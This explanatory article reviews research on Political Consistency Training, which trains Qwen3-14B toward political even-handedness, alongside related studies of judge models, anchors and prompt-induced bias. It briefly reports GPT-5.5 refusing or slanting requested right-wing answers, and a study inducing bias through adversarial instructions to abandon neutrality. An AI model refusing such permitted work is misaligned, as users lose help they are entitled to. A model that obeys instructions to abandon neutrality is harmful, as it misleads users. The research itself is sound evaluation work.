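Suppose the model responds to "Tell me about gun control" with the dates of a few laws and a remark that the issue is complex and polarising. The judge gives the response 4 points for having no slant but 0 for having little substance, so the reward is 4 × 0 = 0. If the researchers had added the scores instead of multiplying them, this evasive answer would have earned 4 out of a possible 7.

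This reward peaks in the middle and falls equally on both sides, whereas PoliTune's training formula had no stopping point. Each topic has its own anchors, so the training can push a model's answers to the right on guns and to the left on trade. This avoids the problem in the earlier example, where one setting controlled the answers on three topics.

The reward favours firm conclusions. A mildly slanted answer with a real conclusion earns 6, while a balanced one that ends by noting that debate continues earns only 4. The model can qualify its conclusion, but it has to commit to a judgment. OpenAI's test treats a model stating political opinions as its own as a form of bias, so training for this reward could lower a model's score on that test.

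### Results

The table shows the results with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 56.6% |
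| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |

Both of Qwen's scores rose by more than 40 points. The training set had about 1,000 prompts, fewer than the examples PoliTune used to make models partisan. But Political Consistency Training also needs anchors, judges and newly generated answers throughout training.

Newer commercial models do not consistently score higher than older ones. GPT-5 averaged 64.7%, GPT-5.2 averaged 43.0% and GPT-5.5 averaged 57.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's two models in the table are at opposite ends of the commercial group.

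One of the test's five wordings, "Tell me how good (or bad)" something is, also appears in the training requests, and the topics probably overlap. But the trained model did about as well on helpfulness with the other four wordings, scoring between 92.0% and 96.5% on all five.

Anthropic's paired prompts are a more independent check because their wording differs substantially from the training requests. Qwen's even-handedness on them rose from 82% to 98%, eliminating about nine-tenths of its failures, and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% for even-handedness, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82%.

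Grok 4.3 scored only 53%, whereas Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's own test. The earlier evidence that Grok helps both sides equally may therefore no longer hold, although the set-ups may have differed.

Another check measured how a model values the lives of people from different groups. The researchers made it choose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from each group, then calculated how many people from one group it treated as equivalent to a fixed number from another. Before training, Qwen's valuations of people with various political views differed from its valuation of moderates by a typical factor of about 28, which fell to about 5 after training. For race, measured against white people, the factor fell from about 38 to about 3. The training requests did not involve such trade-offs, so the method seems to have changed more than the model's phrasing. The remaining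 gaps are still large, since equal treatment would give a factor of 1.

### Could a system prompt do the same?

Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without Anthropic's even-handedness instructions for Claude.ai, after rewording them slightly to fit any model.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instructions | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
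| With the instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The instructions made Claude's rhetoric more equal but its help less consistent, so the average barely changed. Many answers that the judge had rated fully helpful became only partly helpful.

This is partly a disagreement about what a good answer contains. Anthropic tells Claude to end persuasive writing with opposing perspectives or disputes about the evidence, while the judge accepts at most a brief caveat. Claude can therefore lose points by following its instructions equally well for both sides. The result shows that Anthropic's prompt doesn't satisfy both measures, but one written to satisfy them might do better.

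### Did the model's policy preferences change?

The researchers also checked whether the training had changed which policies the model preferred. They repeatedly asked it to choose between two proposals from a set of 136, then compared its preferences with those of 38 American politicians and party platforms. Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians' preferences. The table shows positions on the axis that best separates the politicians, with Democrats on the negative side.

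| Politician or model | Position |
|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | −11.4 |
| Joe Biden | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 |
| Mitt Romney | +9.5 |
| Donald Trump | +9.7 |

Phan and colleagues write that the training produces "more centrist policy preferences", but also that the model stays within the same range as before. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) goes further and says that political bias can be reduced through training "without changing what a model believes".

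The numbers fit the first description best. Qwen moved 3.1 points to the right, more than the distance between Sanders and Biden and over a third of the way to zero. One would expect such a shift from a reward for conclusions that fall between a left-wing and a right-wing answer. But the model remained clearly on the Democratic side. The size of the shift is also uncertain, because the positions have no margins of error. Zero on this axis depends on which politicians the researchers included, so it may not be the centre of American opinion.

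As in earlier tests, centrist preferences did not guarantee equal treatment. Grok 4.3's preferences are the closest to zero, yet it had the lowest average consistency of the commercial models in the results above. Claude and the trained Qwen have the same political position, but Qwen's average consistency is more than 26 points higher.

### Who defines the middle?

The anchors largely determine what counts as balanced. Suppose the left anchor for a topic is at −0.8 and the right anchor is at +0.4, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The midpoint is −0.2, so the training would reward a slight left lean as perfect balance.

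This could easily happen, because some models are poor at writing one of the anchors. The researchers had four models write anchors and used a judge to check whether each pair differed clearly and leaned in the intended directions. GPT-5.5's anchors were indistinguishable or only faintly different in 55.4% of pairs. In 1.9% of pairs, it refused to write the right-wing answer or slanted it to the left, mostly on race and identity. At least 94% of the pairs from Gemini, Claude and Grok differed strongly.

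But two anchors can differ strongly without being equally far from the centre, and this check did not measure how far each one was. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model will inherit any asymmetry in its anchors, and they have not tested anchors written by people.

The ban on false claims gives some protection on questions of fact. A right-leaning anchor on climate change should not deny that the planet is warming, though it could still use selected true statements to make the evidence sound weaker than it is. The researchers also concede that the midpoint on an issue may not be the position most people would accept. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate and recommend policies. Their example uses language models to simulate the citizens, so a model would again define the target.

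### Models as judges

The main finding held when the researchers rescored most of the models with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek as judges. The trained Qwen had the highest average consistency each time, but the scores depended on the judge. Its sentiment consistency ranged from 61.5% with GPT-5.5 to 45.2% with DeepSeek.

All four judges could still share a mistaken idea of neutrality. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had three judge models score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5, which is somewhat left of centre. If the judges in Political Consistency Training have the same tendency, the answers they call balanced will be slightly right of centre. However, Khetan and Khetan's balanced answer may have leaned left, and they used different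 judges and a different scale.

Judge models' ratings also differ from people's, which is a reason for caution. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people and three judge models rated the political lean of 100 answers. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.626, so they shared about 39% of their variation. The study deliberately used the answers on which the judge models disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary answers may be higher.

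Judges favouring their own answers may be a smaller problem. Amayuelas and colleagues checked their chosen judge, a Gemini model, and found that it rated its own pairs of answers as even-handed 0.45 percentage points less often than the other judges did.

### Longer conversations and other countries

Political Consistency Training uses single requests, but people often discuss politics over several messages. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through role-play scenarios with increasing pressure to take a stance. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' commitment to a stance averaged 3.08 when they answered a direct political question and 4.47 during the scenarios. The direction of their lean changed little between the first and last stages. So a model that gives a balanced first answer may still take a side when a user presses it. The training also doesn't cover users who reveal their politics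 in passing, as in Timoneda's tests of Grok.

The topics and the techniques on the list come from American and Western politics. The researchers expect the method to work in countries with several parties if developers supply suitable topics, but they have not shown this. A single pair of anchors may not suit a country with eight parties, such as Sweden. Given the results of Amayuelas and colleagues, balance in English also does not guarantee balance in other languages.

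### Bias from training and bias from a prompt

Fine-tuning can also quickly make a model less even-handed. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on slanted articles, some progressive and some conservative. The model's even-handedness score on Anthropic's paired prompts fell from 82.0% to 49.8%, so training on partisan writing from both sides did not make it balanced.

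They then tried to stop the model from learning the slant as its normal behaviour. In this version of the training, each prompt named the editorial slant of the article that followed, and at test time the prompt asked for an unbiased answer. The model scored 64.8%, recovering a little under half of the loss. Randomly assigned labels gave no benefit. Qwen's 98% could be similarly fragile if someone later fine-tuned Qwen on slanted text.

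Bias that comes only from a prompt is much easier to remove. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, five small models summarised 100 videos of proceedings in the US Congress. The researchers induced bias with partisan requests and with adversarial instructions to abandon neutrality, then tested several remedies. Another model scored the summaries for neutrality from 1 to 5. The averages below are calculated from the individual models' scores.

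| Source of bias | Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan request | Instructions to reason neutrally before writing | 1.72 | 4.16 |
| Partisan request | DPO | 1.72 | 3.98 |
| Adversarial instructions | The model audits and rewrites its own draft | 2.47 | 4.49 |

The 1.72 is lower than the paper's average of 2.14, mentioned earlier. Whichever figure is used, the remedies brought the summaries close to the models' average with a neutral request (4.24), and self-correction slightly exceeded it. Two of the three remedies required no training.

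These models were already fairly neutral by default, so a remedy only had to restore their usual behaviour. They could also check each summary against a transcript. Qwen3-14B treated the two sides unequally without any partisan instruction, so it had no neutral default to restore. Self-correction might not help much here, because a biased model would be checking its own work.
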